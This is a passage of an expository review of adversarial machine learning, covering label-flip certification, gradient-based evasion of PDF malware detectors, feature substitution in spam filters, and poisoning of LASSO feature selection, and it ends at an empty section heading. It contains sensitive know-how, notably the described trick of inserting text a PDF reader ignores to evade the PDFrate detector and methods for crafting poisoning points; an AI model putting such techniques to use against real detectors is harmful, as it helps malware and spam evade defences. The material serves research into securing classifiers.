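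The bounds can be far apart. On a census data set with 80,136 training examples, the lower bound averaged 87 flips and the upper bound 2,542. Even when a suitable classifier exists, training may not find it. When Gupta and colleagues flipped the labels they had identified and trained a new classifier, they got the desired answer almost every time on a set of tweets, but only 17% of the time on the digits.

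The problem becomes easy if the defender gives up some flexibility. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, consider an SVM without the constant b and with a very small C. If C times the sum of the absolute kernel values is at most 1 for every training example, no example can get beyond the margin, so every multiplier equals C whatever labels the attacker chooses. The score of a new input x is then C × Σ yᵢK(xᵢ, x), a weighted vote of the training examples.

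To find the worst attack on such a vote, an attacker only has to sort the training examples by how much they contribute to the prediction and flip the labels of the largest contributors first. Suppose that five training examples contribute 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4 to a score, leaving out the factor C. The total is 2.0, so the prediction is positive. Flipping the label of the largest contributor subtracts twice 0.9 and leaves 0.2. Flipping the next one as well brings the total to −1.4, so the attacker needs at least two flips to change the prediction.

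Because this calculation takes so little computation, Mohgaonkar and colleagues could apply it to CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images. They still certified some correct predictions against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training data. The certificate covers only label flips, so it does not cover an attacker who adds a new example and chooses its features, as in the 2012 attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues acknowledge that such a small C may not give the best accuracy on clean data, but they report that accuracy remains competitive.

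## Evading trained classifiers and the cost of using few features, 2013 to 2016

Gradient methods also worked for evasion. Earlier evasion methods handled linear classifiers and some simple curved boundaries, but not most SVMs with kernels (Biggio and colleagues, 2014). *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) presented a method that works on any classifier whose score changes smoothly with its input.

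### Following the score downhill

The attacker starts from a malicious sample x⁰, such as a PDF file that carries malware, and looks for the version with the lowest score within a limit on the amount of change:

minimise f(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Here d measures the change, which for a spammer might be the number of altered words. If the attacker stops as soon as the score turns negative, a slight shift of the threshold would catch the sample. A very low score also leaves room for error if the attacker is working from an imperfect copy of the classifier.

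Because the classifier stays fixed, the gradient is much easier to compute than in the poisoning attack. For a linear classifier, it is the weight vector w. For an SVM with a kernel, it is Σ αᵢyᵢ∇K(x, xᵢ), summed over the training examples. With the RBF kernel, a step against this gradient moves the sample towards legitimate support vectors and away from malicious ones.

Descent on the score alone can lead into regions that contain no training data. The score there is almost arbitrary, and the search may get stuck while it is still positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term:

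minimise f(x) − (μ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over n legitimate samples. The function k equals 1 when x coincides with xᵢ and shrinks towards 0 as x moves away from xᵢ, at a rate set by h. The sum is large where legitimate samples are dense, so the term moves the attack towards them. The group called this mimicry, and the constant μ sets its strength. Mimicry makes the route less direct, so the attacker may need more changes to reach the same score.

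The attacker then moves the sample in small steps, as in the poisoning attack, but down the gradient instead of up. If the total change exceeds d_max, the attacker moves the sample back to the edge of the permitted region.

When features are whole numbers, such as word counts, the attacker instead makes the permitted change that best matches the direction of descent.

The main test used detectors of malicious PDFs. A PDF consists of linked objects, each labelled with a keyword such as /PageLayout, and the detectors' features were counts of about 100 keywords. The attacker could only add keywords, because deleting an object can break the file, while the format makes it easy to append new ones. Biggio and colleagues took 500 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and 500 benign files from the web, and used half for training and half for testing. They set each detector's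 threshold so that 0.5% of benign files raised a false alarm.

Adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past the linear SVM, whatever the value of C. A linear score has the same gradient everywhere, so the attack kept adding whichever keyword lowered the score most, usually /Linearized, which occurs mainly in legitimate files. SVMs with the RBF kernel were harder to evade. Mimicry made the attack on one RBF SVM much more successful, but it hindered the attack on the linear SVM, which already worked without it.

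The attack at first worked far less well against neural networks than against SVMs, because the networks' scores were almost flat away from the boundary and gave it no direction to follow. It worked much better once the mimicry term supplied a direction. A classifier can therefore look secure in a test merely because the attack is weak.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker with limited knowledge, who trained a copy of the detector on 100 files that the detector had labelled. Attacks prepared on the copy evaded the real detector only slightly less often. However, the 100 files came from the same collection as the detector's training data, and a real attacker may not find files that match it so well.

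### An attack on a working detector

Two members of the group, Šrndić and Laskov, then attacked a detector that other people had built and put online. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014) targets PDFrate, a service that estimates how likely a PDF is to be malicious. PDFrate uses a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on each file, and reports the percentage that vote "malicious". Šrndić and Laskov used an SVM to carry out the attack.

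Šrndić and Laskov changed PDFrate's features without breaking the malware by exploiting a difference in how PDFrate and PDF readers process a file. PDFrate searches the raw bytes from beginning to end. A PDF reader starts at the end, where a pointer gives the location of an index of the file's objects. PDF readers therefore ignore text inserted between the index and the pointer, but PDFrate counts it. This let an attacker set 35 of PDFrate's 202 features freely and increase another 33.

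The features also depend on each other. In one file, the attack called for an author field that had length 0 but contained several characters, and the finished file had an author field of length 11. Šrndić and Laskov accepted such discrepancies and hoped the result would be close enough.

They disguised 100 malicious files from PDFrate's own training set, which should be the hardest to get past it. PDFrate had originally scored all but three at 100%. The first attack copied the feature values of benign files, trying 30 benign files for each malicious one and keeping the most promising result. The second was the 2013 gradient attack. It cannot run on a random forest, whose score changes in jumps, so they trained an SVM as a stand-in.

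The attacker always knew many of the features, but not always the training data or the algorithm. When the attacker knew only these features, copying benign files lowered the median score to 42%, and the gradient attack lowered it to about 33%. Copying benign files with knowledge of all three lowered it the most, to 28%. Keeping the algorithm and training data secret thus gave PDFrate little protection. The attack based on a stand-in SVM worked even when that SVM, trained on substitute files, classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. A separate malware analysis service confirmed that the altered files remained malicious.

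PDFrate's designers had proposed defending it by disguising some malicious training files as they expected attackers to. Šrndić and Laskov found that this worked when the defender anticipated the right attack, but accuracy on attackers' disguised files fell below 10% when the defender had prepared for a different one.

PDFrate was an unusually convenient target because its designers had published most of its features and the model under attack was never retrained. The inserted text is also easy to find for anyone who knows where to look, although Šrndić and Laskov thought an attacker could hide the changes better with more work.

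### How far a linear score can fall

For a linear classifier, simple arithmetic gives the worst case. If the attacker changes each feature xᵢ by δᵢ, the score changes by Σ wᵢδᵢ, so it cannot fall by more than Σ |wᵢ||δᵢ|. Suppose that the total change, Σ |δᵢ|, is at most ε. Replacing every |wᵢ| with the largest one shows that the score can fall by at most ε times the largest absolute weight. Other limits on the change give similar results:

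| Limit on the change | Largest possible fall in the score | Attack that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| Total change at most ε | ε × largest absolute weight | Put the whole change into the feature with that weight |
| Straight-line distance at most ε | ε × ‖w‖ | Change each feature in proportion to its weight |
| No single feature changes by more than ε | ε × sum of absolute weights | Change every feature by ε in the harmful direction |

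Measures of size such as total change and straight-line distance are norms, and each has a dual norm that applies to the weights. In every row, the score falls by at most ε times the dual norm of the weights. Restrictions on the features, such as allowing the attacker only to add keywords, may make the fall smaller but never larger. The first row explains why, when the total number of added keywords was limited, the best attack on the linear PDF detector was to repeat a single keyword.

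The formula also suggests why a detector with few features may be easier to evade. For example, suppose a malicious sample scores 2.0 on each of two linear detectors that have a bias b of −0.5 and flag anything scoring 0 or above.

The first detector reaches this score with two present features of weight 1.25, since 2 × 1.25 − 0.5 = 2.0. Removing one lowers the score to 0.75, and removing both lowers it to −0.5, so the attacker needs two removals. The second detector reaches it with ten present features of weight 0.25, since 10 × 0.25 − 0.5 = 2.0. Each removal lowers the score by only 0.25. After eight removals the score is exactly 0, which still counts as malware, so the attacker needs nine.

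Feature selection tends to turn a detector that spreads its weight over many features into one that relies on a few. If ten words carry much the same information, LASSO may keep one or two of them and give those large weights, while ridge regression spreads the weight over all ten. Without an attacker, the two filters may be equally accurate.

### Swapping one word for another

In *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014), Li and Vorobeychik studied another weakness of reduced feature sets. An attacker can often replace a feature that the classifier uses with one that the designer discarded. If a filter gives "money" a large weight but ignores "cash", a spammer can write "cash" without changing the message's meaning. A deliberate misspelling works too. The problem extends beyond spam, since a malicious script could use substitutes for many Unix commands.

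Li and Vorobeychik adapted Lowd and Meek's cost model by grouping interchangeable features into classes and assigning zero cost to swaps within a class. This greatly reduced the cost of attacks, and larger classes reduced it further. An analyst who ignores substitution will therefore overestimate the attacker's costs.

Li and Vorobeychik then tested how many features a classifier should use. They used emails from the company Enron, messages from a linguistics mailing list, and a set of internet advertisements. Each round on the Enron data used 3,172 emails for training, 2,000 for testing, and between 5 and 1,000 features. They kept the features whose frequencies differed most between the two classes, then trained naive Bayes, a neural network, and SVMs with linear and RBF kernels. They also simulated an attacker whose queries and changes were limited.

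Without an attacker, the error was typically lowest at a moderate number of features, and adding more did not help. The best number tended to be higher when there was an attacker. When malicious messages made up a large share of the traffic, evasion could account for most of the errors, and substitution could increase errors further.

One remedy was to merge each class of interchangeable words into a single feature that records whether any of them is present, so that swapping one for another leaves the feature unchanged. This often worked well on the Enron emails but relatively poorly on the mailing list. Li and Vorobeychik's other remedy was to train a linear classifier against simulated attackers, with a LASSO penalty to limit the number of features. This classifier had much lower error than the alternatives on all three data sets. As they allowed the attacker more queries, more of the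 classifier's weights were non-zero after training.

### A study that favoured sparse weights

*On Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (Wang, Liu and Chawla, 2014) reached a different conclusion about the LASSO penalty, finding that it gives the best defence against attackers who change only a few features. Most earlier models let the attacker change every feature and penalised the total size of the change. Wang, Liu and Chawla argued that a spammer will change only a few features, because the message must still work as spam. The journal version, *Sparse Feature Attacks in Adversarial Learning* (2018), reaches the same conclusion.

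This seems to contradict the worked example, in which an attacker who changes few features does best against concentrated weights. The way the attacker chose features may explain the difference. Bao, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) say in *Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks through Embedded Feature Selection* that the attacker in the 2014 experiments picked them at random. The average damage from random picks depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which LASSO keeps small. An attacker who knows the weights would instead change the features with the largest ones, and LASSO allows the total to be concentrated in a few features. Bao and colleagues also point out that the 2014 study did not compare either penalty with a model trained without one.

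### Choosing features with the attacker in mind

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, kept the aim of using few features but changed how to choose them. Ordinary selection looks for the subset that gives the most accurate classifier. They looked for the subset that maximises

accuracy + κ × hardness of evasion

Hardness of evasion is the smallest change that gets a malicious sample past the classifier, averaged over the malicious samples. When the classifier is linear and change is measured by straight-line distance, the nearest point on the boundary is x − f(x)w/‖w‖². For other classifiers, Zhang and colleagues ran a gradient search from both the malicious sample and the nearest legitimate one, and kept the closer result. The constant κ sets how much accuracy the designer trades for security.

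Trying every subset of features would take too long, so the method adds or removes features one at a time. Forward selection starts with no features. At each step, it trains a classifier with each remaining feature added, measures the classifier's accuracy, and attacks it to measure hardness. It then keeps the feature with the best combined result. Backward elimination starts with all the features and removes one at each step. Both procedures are standard except for the simulated attack, which makes selection slower. Designers usually select features before deployment, when speed matters less. Wu and Li (2018), in *Adversarial mRMR against Evasion Attacks*, later proposed an adversary-aware method of the filter type, which ranks features without retraining the classifier for every candidate subset.

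Zhang and colleagues tested their method on two tasks:

| | Spam | Malicious PDFs |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Linear SVM | SVM with RBF kernel |
| Features to choose from | 500 words | 114 keywords |
| Selection | Forward | Backward |
| Value of κ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Training and test samples per run | 2,500 and 2,500 | 500 and 500 |
| Runs | 5 | 10 |
| Strongest attack | 20 words changed | 50 keywords added |

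They compared detection rates with the threshold set to flag 1% of legitimate samples. On spam, the new method and ordinary feature selection did about equally well without an attack, but under attack the new method was significantly better at all four subset sizes shown, from 100 to 400 words, whether or not the attacker knew the exact classifier. The new method delayed evasion but did not prevent it. An attacker who had only a copy of the filter but knew which words it used could still get through almost every time by changing up to 20 words.

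The evidence from PDFs is weaker. Detection under attack was better on average in most cases, but when the attacker knew the classifier exactly, results varied so much between runs that few of the differences were statistically significant. When the attacker had only a copy of the classifier, the differences were significant for subsets of 23, 46 and 68 keywords, except under the weakest attacks.

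Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea behind the worked example, that evenly spread weights make a classifier harder to evade. Earlier researchers had proposed evenness as a quick measure of security that requires no simulated attack. Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers on 200 samples each and found almost no correlation between how even the weights were and how hard the classifier was to evade. They suggest that evenness fails as a measure because it ignores the data. The worked example holds the score and the features present in the sample fixed, but in practice an evenly weighted classifier may give malicious samples lower scores to begin with, or put weight on features that are easy to change. Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) likewise described even weights as a rule of thumb, and said nobody clearly understood when it worked. Later work on hardening linear classifiers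 took up that problem.

### The case for fewer features

Bao and colleagues disputed the view that feature selection weakens classifiers. They argued that every feature gives the attacker something to manipulate, and that irrelevant features do so without helping classification. In their example, two classes of ten training points each differ in only one of two features. An SVM trained on both features gives the irrelevant one some weight because of chance patterns in the sample. This tilts the boundary away from the ideal, so small changes can move a point across it. An SVM trained on the relevant feature alone learns a boundary much closer to the ideal.

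They also objected to how earlier studies compared classifiers. Changing five words is a large change for a filter that uses ten words but a small one for a filter that uses a thousand. They therefore divided the smallest successful change by the largest possible change, assuming that every feature lies between 0 and 1. With m features, this means dividing the total change by m and the straight-line distance by √m. A limit on the change to any single feature needs no adjustment.

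Applied to the two detectors in the worked example, with fractional changes allowed, this adjustment removes the whole difference:

| Measure of change | Needed with two features | Needed with ten features | After adjustment, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total change | 1.6 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.13 | 2.53 | 0.8 |
| Largest change to one feature | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

For spam, the unadjusted figures seem more relevant, because a spammer's effort depends on the number of words that have to be rewritten, not on the percentage of the filter's vocabulary they represent. The adjusted figures matter more if a large relative change makes the attack easier to notice.

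Bao and colleagues tested logistic regression with a LASSO penalty on images of the digits 7 and 9, on ransomware and on malicious PDFs. Their unadjusted results on the digits partly agree with the earlier studies. Evading the full model, with 784 pixels, took three times as much total change as evading a model with 10 pixels, but when the attacker could alter every pixel slightly, the small model withstood changes ten times as large. Selection therefore made these classifiers weaker against a few large changes and stronger against many small ones. The dual-norm formula would predict this if selection reduced the sum of the weights but left the largest ones large.

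After adjustment, the small model came out ahead on all three measures, by factors of 4, 7 and 10. The first factor appears to be an error. If the full model needs three times the total change but has 78.4 times as many features, the adjusted advantage of the small model should be about 26. Bao and colleagues then averaged the three adjusted measures into a security score and compared it with the loss of accuracy:

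| Data | Features kept | Security score relative to the full model | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 of 784 | about 2 times | about 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times | about 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6% |
| Malicious PDFs | 10 of 114 | about 1.7 times | 0.3% |

To support the adjustment, they measured how far the attack samples differed statistically from clean ones. The difference grew as the number of features fell, so they concluded that attacks on small models are easier to detect. But the difference between two sets of clean samples grew by about the same proportion. A detector has to tell attacks apart from this ordinary variation, so the result supports the adjustment less than it first appears to.

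The choice of features may matter more than their number. When attackers only want malicious samples to pass as benign, Bao and colleagues suggest discarding only features that indicate benign behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' selection method had a similar effect on the PDFs, although it had no explicit rule for this, because it mainly kept keywords that were more common in malicious files. An attacker who can add keywords but not remove them gains little by adding more of these.

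## Poisoning feature selection, 2015

Zhang and colleagues chose features with later evasion in mind, but assumed that nobody had tampered with the data they were choosing from. Xiao and colleagues dropped that assumption and distinguished two kinds of attack. An integrity attack changes the selection only slightly. For example, a spammer might want a filter to ignore a few words that appear in every advertisement, or to rely on words that are easy to swap. In an availability attack, the attacker wants a selection so poor that the detector makes as many errors as possible. Xiao and colleagues worked out the availability attack in full, against LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net.

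### What the attacker maximises

The attacker adds an example x_c with a fixed label y_c. They hold n other examples, either the real training data or substitutes from the same source, and want to

maximise W(x_c) = (1/n) × Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ × Ω(w)

The weights w and the constant b come from training on all n + 1 examples, including the attack point x_c, but the sum leaves out x_c because the detector will not have to classify it later.

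W is the quantity that training minimises, but without the attack point. Training on the clean data alone therefore gives W its lowest possible value, and any change that the attack point causes in the weights can only raise it. The attacker is trying to increase the loss, and a change in the selected features is a by-product, since W does not depend directly on which features the method selects.

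### The kink in the LASSO penalty

As in the 2012 attack on SVMs, the attacker climbs the gradient of W, which requires knowing how the weights respond when x_c moves. LASSO makes this harder. The gradient includes rₖ, the slope of the penalty for each weight wₖ. For ridge regression, rₖ is wₖ. For LASSO, it is +1 if the weight is positive and −1 if it is negative, but at zero the graph of |wₖ| has a kink, and any value from −1 to +1 counts as a slope, called a subgradient. Because LASSO sets many weights to exactly zero, the attacker seems to face a huge number of possible directions.

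The conditions for an optimal solution remove the ambiguity. Once training has finished, the data's pull on each weight exactly balances the penalty:

(1/N) × Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)xᵢₖ + λrₖ = 0

Here N = n + 1, and the sum includes the attack point. After training, the attacker knows everything in this equation except rₖ and can solve for it. For example, if λ = 0.1 and the first term is −0.04, then rₖ = 0.4.

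The equation also shows how poisoning can get a feature selected. A feature stays out as long as the first term, the average of error times feature value, is smaller than λ in absolute value. If λ = 0.1 and a feature's average over 300 clean files is 0.06, adding fifteen attack files, each with a feature value of 1 and an error of 1, raises the average to (300 × 0.06 + 15) / 315 ≈ 0.105. LASSO then selects the feature unless the other weights adjust enough to bring the average back below λ.

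To find the response to a small move dx_c, Xiao and colleagues differentiated the balance equations. Let S be the average of the matrices xᵢxᵢᵀ, μ the average example and I the identity matrix. Then

(S + λV) dw + μ db = −(1/N)(x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c)I) dx_c

μᵀ dw + db = −(1/N) wᵀ dx_c

The matrix V is zero for LASSO, I for ridge regression and (1 − ρ)I for the elastic net. With d features, the system has d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns. The SVM attack needed equations only for the margin support vectors and the constant, whereas with squared loss every training example affects the equations through S and μ.

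For LASSO, the equations in this form are only approximate. If a weight is zero and its rₖ lies strictly between −1 and 1, a small move of the attack point changes rₖ but leaves the weight at zero. An exact calculation would therefore include only the selected features, but these equations let every weight move. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, solved this problem by smoothing the penalty. They replaced the absolute value of each weight with an upper bound and added a logarithmic term that keeps the weight within that bound. Their formula for how the weights respond to the attack point has an extra term for each feature. As the smoothing weakens, this term vanishes for selected features and grows without limit for the others, which holds their weights at zero.

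### The search

The attacker can optimise many points together:

1. Start with a set of attack points whose labels are fixed, and train on the attacker's data plus all of these points.
2. Take one attack point, compute the gradient of W and add it to the point's features.
3. If the result lies outside the permitted region, project it to the nearest permitted point, as in the 2012 attack. The line from the old position to the projected one is the search direction.
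4. Try the whole step in that direction. If W does not rise enough, shorten the step by a constant factor and try again. This is a line search.
5. Retrain and do the same for the next attack point, returning to the first after the last.
6. Stop when a full round barely changes W.

The test in step 4 of the published pseudocode is reversed. It accepts a step when W falls by enough, but the attack is meant to maximize W.

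The search revisits earlier points, so it is more flexible than adding points one at a time and never moving them again. For features that take only certain values, such as whole-number counts, Xiao and colleagues suggest changing the features with the largest gradients one at a time and keeping the change that raises W most. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) addresses this kind of problem for categories coded as on/off variables. Its heuristic produced stronger attacks than earlier methods on two public data sets.

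### The test on malicious PDFs

Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious PDFs from Contagio and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. As in the 2013 evasion tests, the features were keyword counts. The 114 keywords came from the first 1,000 files. They capped each count at 20 to limit the influence of any one attack point and divided it by 20 so that every feature lay between 0 and 1.

In each of five runs, they trained on 300 files, tested on 5,000, and added up to 75 attack points, or 20% of the resulting training set. They chose the best λ for each method, but later critics objected that λ stayed fixed as the poisoning increased. For comparison, they ran a simple attack that copies random training files and flips the copies' labels.

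LASSO's error rose from about 2% to 20%. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better, and the simple attack did much less harm. An attacker with 300 substitute files from the same collection did about as well as one with the real training files.

These results come from small training sets, with fewer than three files per feature. Xiao and colleagues left open how the damage depends on that ratio. As with the 2012 attack, a real attacker would also have to build a file with the chosen feature values and get it into the training set with the intended label.

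### Measuring the change in the selection

The error rate does not show whether the detector still uses the same features. In *How to Measure the Stability of Feature Selection*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown define a selection method's stability by how much its feature preferences vary when the data change slightly. Brown and the other researchers behind the 2015 attack measured stability with a consistency index that Ludmila Kuncheva proposed in 2007.

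Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted a score that would reveal how chance variation affects which features are selected. Many selection methods add one feature at a time, choosing the one that seems to improve accuracy most. Since accuracy is only an estimate, a different random split of the data can change an early choice and therefore the choices that follow.

Counting the features that two selections share is not enough, because even random selections overlap. If each contains k of the d features, a feature in the first has probability k/d of being in the second, so the expected overlap is k²/d. For an actual overlap of r, the index is

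(r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d) = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is the most it could be. Identical selections score 1, and random ones score 0 on average. With 114 features and selections of 30, random selections share about 7.9 features on average, and the index takes these values:

| Features shared, of 30 | Calculation | Consistency index |
|---|---|---|
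| 30 | (3,420 − 900) / 2,520 | 1 |
| 20 | (2,280 − 900) / 2,520 | 0.55 |
| 8 | (912 − 900) / 2,520 | about 0 |
| 0 | (0 − 900) / 2,520 | −0.36 |

The correction matters even more for larger selections, which overlap more by chance. Two random selections of 50 keywords share about 22, or 44%, but their index is also about 0.

Xiao and colleagues ranked the features by absolute weight and compared the top 30, and then the top 50, with and without poisoning. The index fell quickly towards zero for LASSO and the elastic net, while ridge regression was more robust. They report that less than 5% poisoning, here at most 15 added files, was enough to make LASSO's feature selection almost random.

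The attack may not have caused all of this disagreement. Xiao and colleagues averaged the index over all pairs of clean and poisoned selections, so it may also reflect ordinary differences between training sets of only 300 files. If a method gives fewer than 30 features a non-zero weight, the rest of its top 30 is an arbitrary choice among features with zero weight. Neither effect explains why the index fell as poisoning increased, but both could make a value near zero easier to reach.

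### Changed features and wrong predictions

A poisoned detector can select quite different features and still make mostly correct predictions. About half of the PDFs were malicious, so guessing would give an error of about 50%. LASSO's error was 20% even at the maximum amount of poisoning, though its selection had become almost random at much lower amounts. This is probably because many keywords carry overlapping information, so a different set works nearly as well.

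Whether a changed selection matters in itself depends on what people use it for. The owner of a malware scanner mainly cares about errors, while a medical researcher may read the selected features as the factors that influence a disease. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a drug company that poisons medical data to make an irrelevant factor look important, so it can advertise a medicine. A changed selection can also do harm later if it makes the detector rely on features that an attacker can easily alter to evade detection.

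Xiao and colleagues conclude that an attacker can completely control the selection. Their experiment does not go that far, because making a choice random is different from dictating it. Li and colleagues did demonstrate control. Their attacker divides the features into those to suppress, those to promote and those to leave alone, and minimises

Σ aᵢŵᵢ² (suppress) − Σ bᵢŵᵢ² (promote) + Σ cᵢ(ŵᵢ − wᵢ)² (leave alone)

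Here wᵢ is a feature's original weight, ŵᵢ is its weight after the attack, and the positive constants aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ set the priorities. The last sum makes the attack harder to notice. In a test on artificial data with 50 features, the attack suppressed one chosen weight and promoted another while leaving the rest almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues also attacked a LASSO model that predicts the octane rating of petrol from its spectrum at 401 wavelengths. The attack suppressed two important wavelengths, left two others almost unchanged, and made LASSO select two that it had previously ignored. On test samples, the share of the variation in octane ratings that the model explained fell from 0.979 to 0.694. However, this attacker is much stronger than one who adds a few files to a collection, because they see the whole data set and can alter every training sample, including its measured octane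 rating, within a limit on the total change. The model was also trained on only 48 samples.

### Why sparsity can hurt

These results seem to contradict LASSO's reputation for robustness. Xiao and colleagues explain them by splitting a model's error into variance, which comes from chance differences between training sets, and bias, the systematic error that remains on average. LASSO lowers variance by using few features, but this increases bias. The tradeoff works well when the data contain random noise, which tends to cancel out over many examples. Attack points do not cancel out, because the attacker chooses them to push the model in a harmful direction. They add bias, and a sparse model has no protection against it.

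The argument is plausible, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure the two components. It also does not distinguish LASSO from ridge regression, since both accept bias to reduce variance. They also suggest that ridge spreads its weights more evenly, so each training point has less effect on the ranking. This seems to explain better why ridge's ranking held up.

Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, proved exactly what kind of robustness LASSO has. Imagine an opponent who may alter the recorded values of each feature k across the whole training set, as long as the column of changes has length at most cₖ. Let X be the table of feature values and y the list of targets. For given weights w, the largest training error that the opponent can cause is

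‖y − Xw‖ + Σ cₖ|wₖ|

When all the cₖ are equal, minimising this worst case is equivalent to LASSO for a suitable λ. But the theorem covers only an opponent who cannot change targets or add examples, so it gives no protection against the 2015 attack.

In the same paper, Xu and colleagues also proved a negative result about LASSO's uniform stability, which measures the largest change in loss, on any test example, that removing one training example can cause. For ridge regression, this change shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. For LASSO, it may not shrink at all. Removing one example can change the loss by as much as the largest loss LASSO could have on a test example with target 0 in a problem with half as many features.

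In their proof, Xu and colleagues include every feature twice. As long as the two copies agree, LASSO can use either one. They then add a training example with a target of 0, in which the first copy is all zeros and the second is not. A model that uses only the first copy fits this example perfectly. If the example is removed, a model that uses only the second copy fits the remaining training data just as well, but its prediction for the removed example can be badly wrong.

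A small case shows the effect. In each of 100 emails, two features and the target all have the same value, either 1 or −1. The model has no constant b, and training minimises the sum of ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² plus 10 times the penalty. The extra example has feature values 0 and 1 and a target of 0.

| Method | Weights without the extra example | Weights with it | Change in the score of the extra example |
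|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | 0 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0 | from 0.9 to 0 |
| Ridge regression | 0.476 and 0.476 | 0.498 and 0.452 | from 0.476 to 0.452 |

Without the extra example, LASSO has many equally good solutions, because any way of dividing 0.9 between the two features gives the same objective value. The table shows the least favourable one. An exact tie isn't necessary, though. If the second feature is 1% larger than the first in every example, LASSO has only one solution in each case, and the score of the extra example still falls from 0.90 to 0.10.

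In the table, a single email makes LASSO switch from one feature to the other. The two versions give different scores only to unusual emails in which the features disagree, and an attacker planning evasion would look for such an email.

*Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) gives a more general theorem that includes the LASSO result as a special case. The theorem describes the worst case, so it does not predict how many poisoned files a particular detector can withstand. Duplicate features cannot fully explain the 2015 results. The proof for LASSO does not apply to the elastic net, because the ridge part of its penalty makes it divide weight between duplicates, but the elastic net's selections also quickly became almost random.

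Stability like ridge regression's also gives only limited protection against poisoning. If each of the n training examples can change the loss by at most K/n, an attacker who controls 5% of them may still be able to change the loss by about 0.05K, however large n is.

### When the attacker cannot see the training data

Xiao and colleagues found that substitute data worked about as well for the attacker as the real training set. Deng and colleagues proved that this does not hold for every feature selection problem. They compared an attacker who sees the training data with one who knows only the probability distribution it comes from. Each may add k examples of limited size, and succeeds by changing which features LASSO selects. For any k and any two probabilities ε₁ < ε₂, there is a problem in which the attacker who sees the data can succeed with probability at least ε₂, while the other succeeds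 with probability at most ε₁.

The proof relies on the fact that an irrelevant feature sometimes matches the target fairly well by coincidence, so a few added examples are enough to get it selected. If each of 5,000 irrelevant features has a 0.1% chance of being vulnerable in this way, the probability that at least one is vulnerable exceeds 99%. An attacker who sees the data can find a vulnerable feature, but one who doesn't must guess, with only a 0.1% chance of being right. The limit on the size of the added examples prevents the attacker from promoting every feature at once.

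Experiments supported the theorem. In one data set, with 19,993 gene measurements for 187 smokers, even an attacker who saw half of the data could not identify the most vulnerable gene. On handwritten digits, which are less noisy, seeing a much smaller share of the data helped the attacker.

The two findings are compatible. The PDF detector had only 114 features and more training files than features, so an attacker had fewer coincidences to find. Xiao and colleagues' attacker also wanted to raise the error in general and did not have to find one vulnerable feature. Keeping training data secret therefore seems most useful when features far outnumber examples, as in genetics. Deng and colleagues distinguish this from security through obscurity because their attacker knows the algorithm and the distribution and lacks only the random sample, much as an attacker in cryptography lacks only the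 key.

### Filters and wrappers, 2026

The 2015 attack covers only embedded methods. It leaves out filters, and also wrapper methods, which train the classifier repeatedly on different subsets of features. Meymani and Razavi-Far (2026), in *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks*, compared four techniques:

- Univariate mutual information, a filter, scores each feature by how much it reveals about the class.
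- Recursive feature elimination, a wrapper, repeatedly trains a model and discards the least important feature.
- Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values at a time and measures how much the model's performance drops.
- Principal component analysis does not select features but combines them into a smaller number of new ones.

The experiments used five kinds of classifier and a data set with 16 classes, more than 260 features and more than 11,000 samples. One attack flipped 5% or 15% of the training labels, choosing examples near an SVM's boundary. Another planted a backdoor by adding a small trigger to 20% of the training examples and giving them the attacker's label, so that the model would associate the trigger with that label. An evasion attack added the same number to every feature of every test example.

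For each technique, Meymani and Razavi-Far calculated how much an attack lowered performance with all the features and subtracted how much it lowered performance after reduction. A positive result means that reduction lessened the attack's effect. For the SVM's accuracy, the result was positive for all four techniques under every attack. Permutation importance helped most, followed by mutual information, while recursive elimination and principal component analysis helped only a little. For decision trees, reduction made little difference against poisoning, and recursive elimination made the evasion attack more damaging. None of the techniques consistently helped random forests.

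This is more favourable to feature selection than the 2015 results, but the attacks were different. Although Meymani and Razavi-Far ran the selection on poisoned data, they designed their attacks to mislead the classifiers, not the selection. Their measure also gives a higher score for a smaller loss of performance, even when the final performance is worse. If a classifier's accuracy fell from 95% to 85% with all its features, and from 80% to 75% after selection, it would get a positive score of 10 − 5 = 5 points, although selection made it less accurate both with and without the attack.

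Other researchers are trying to make sparse selection more stable. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial LassoNet* that selection with the LASSO penalty is often brittle when data contain noise or misleading correlations. They trained LassoNet, which combines sparse feature selection with a neural network, on inputs altered to make its task harder. On a set of coloured digit images, this made the selected features 6.3% more reproducible and barely changed their number.

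## Hardening linear classifiers against evasion, 2016 to 2020

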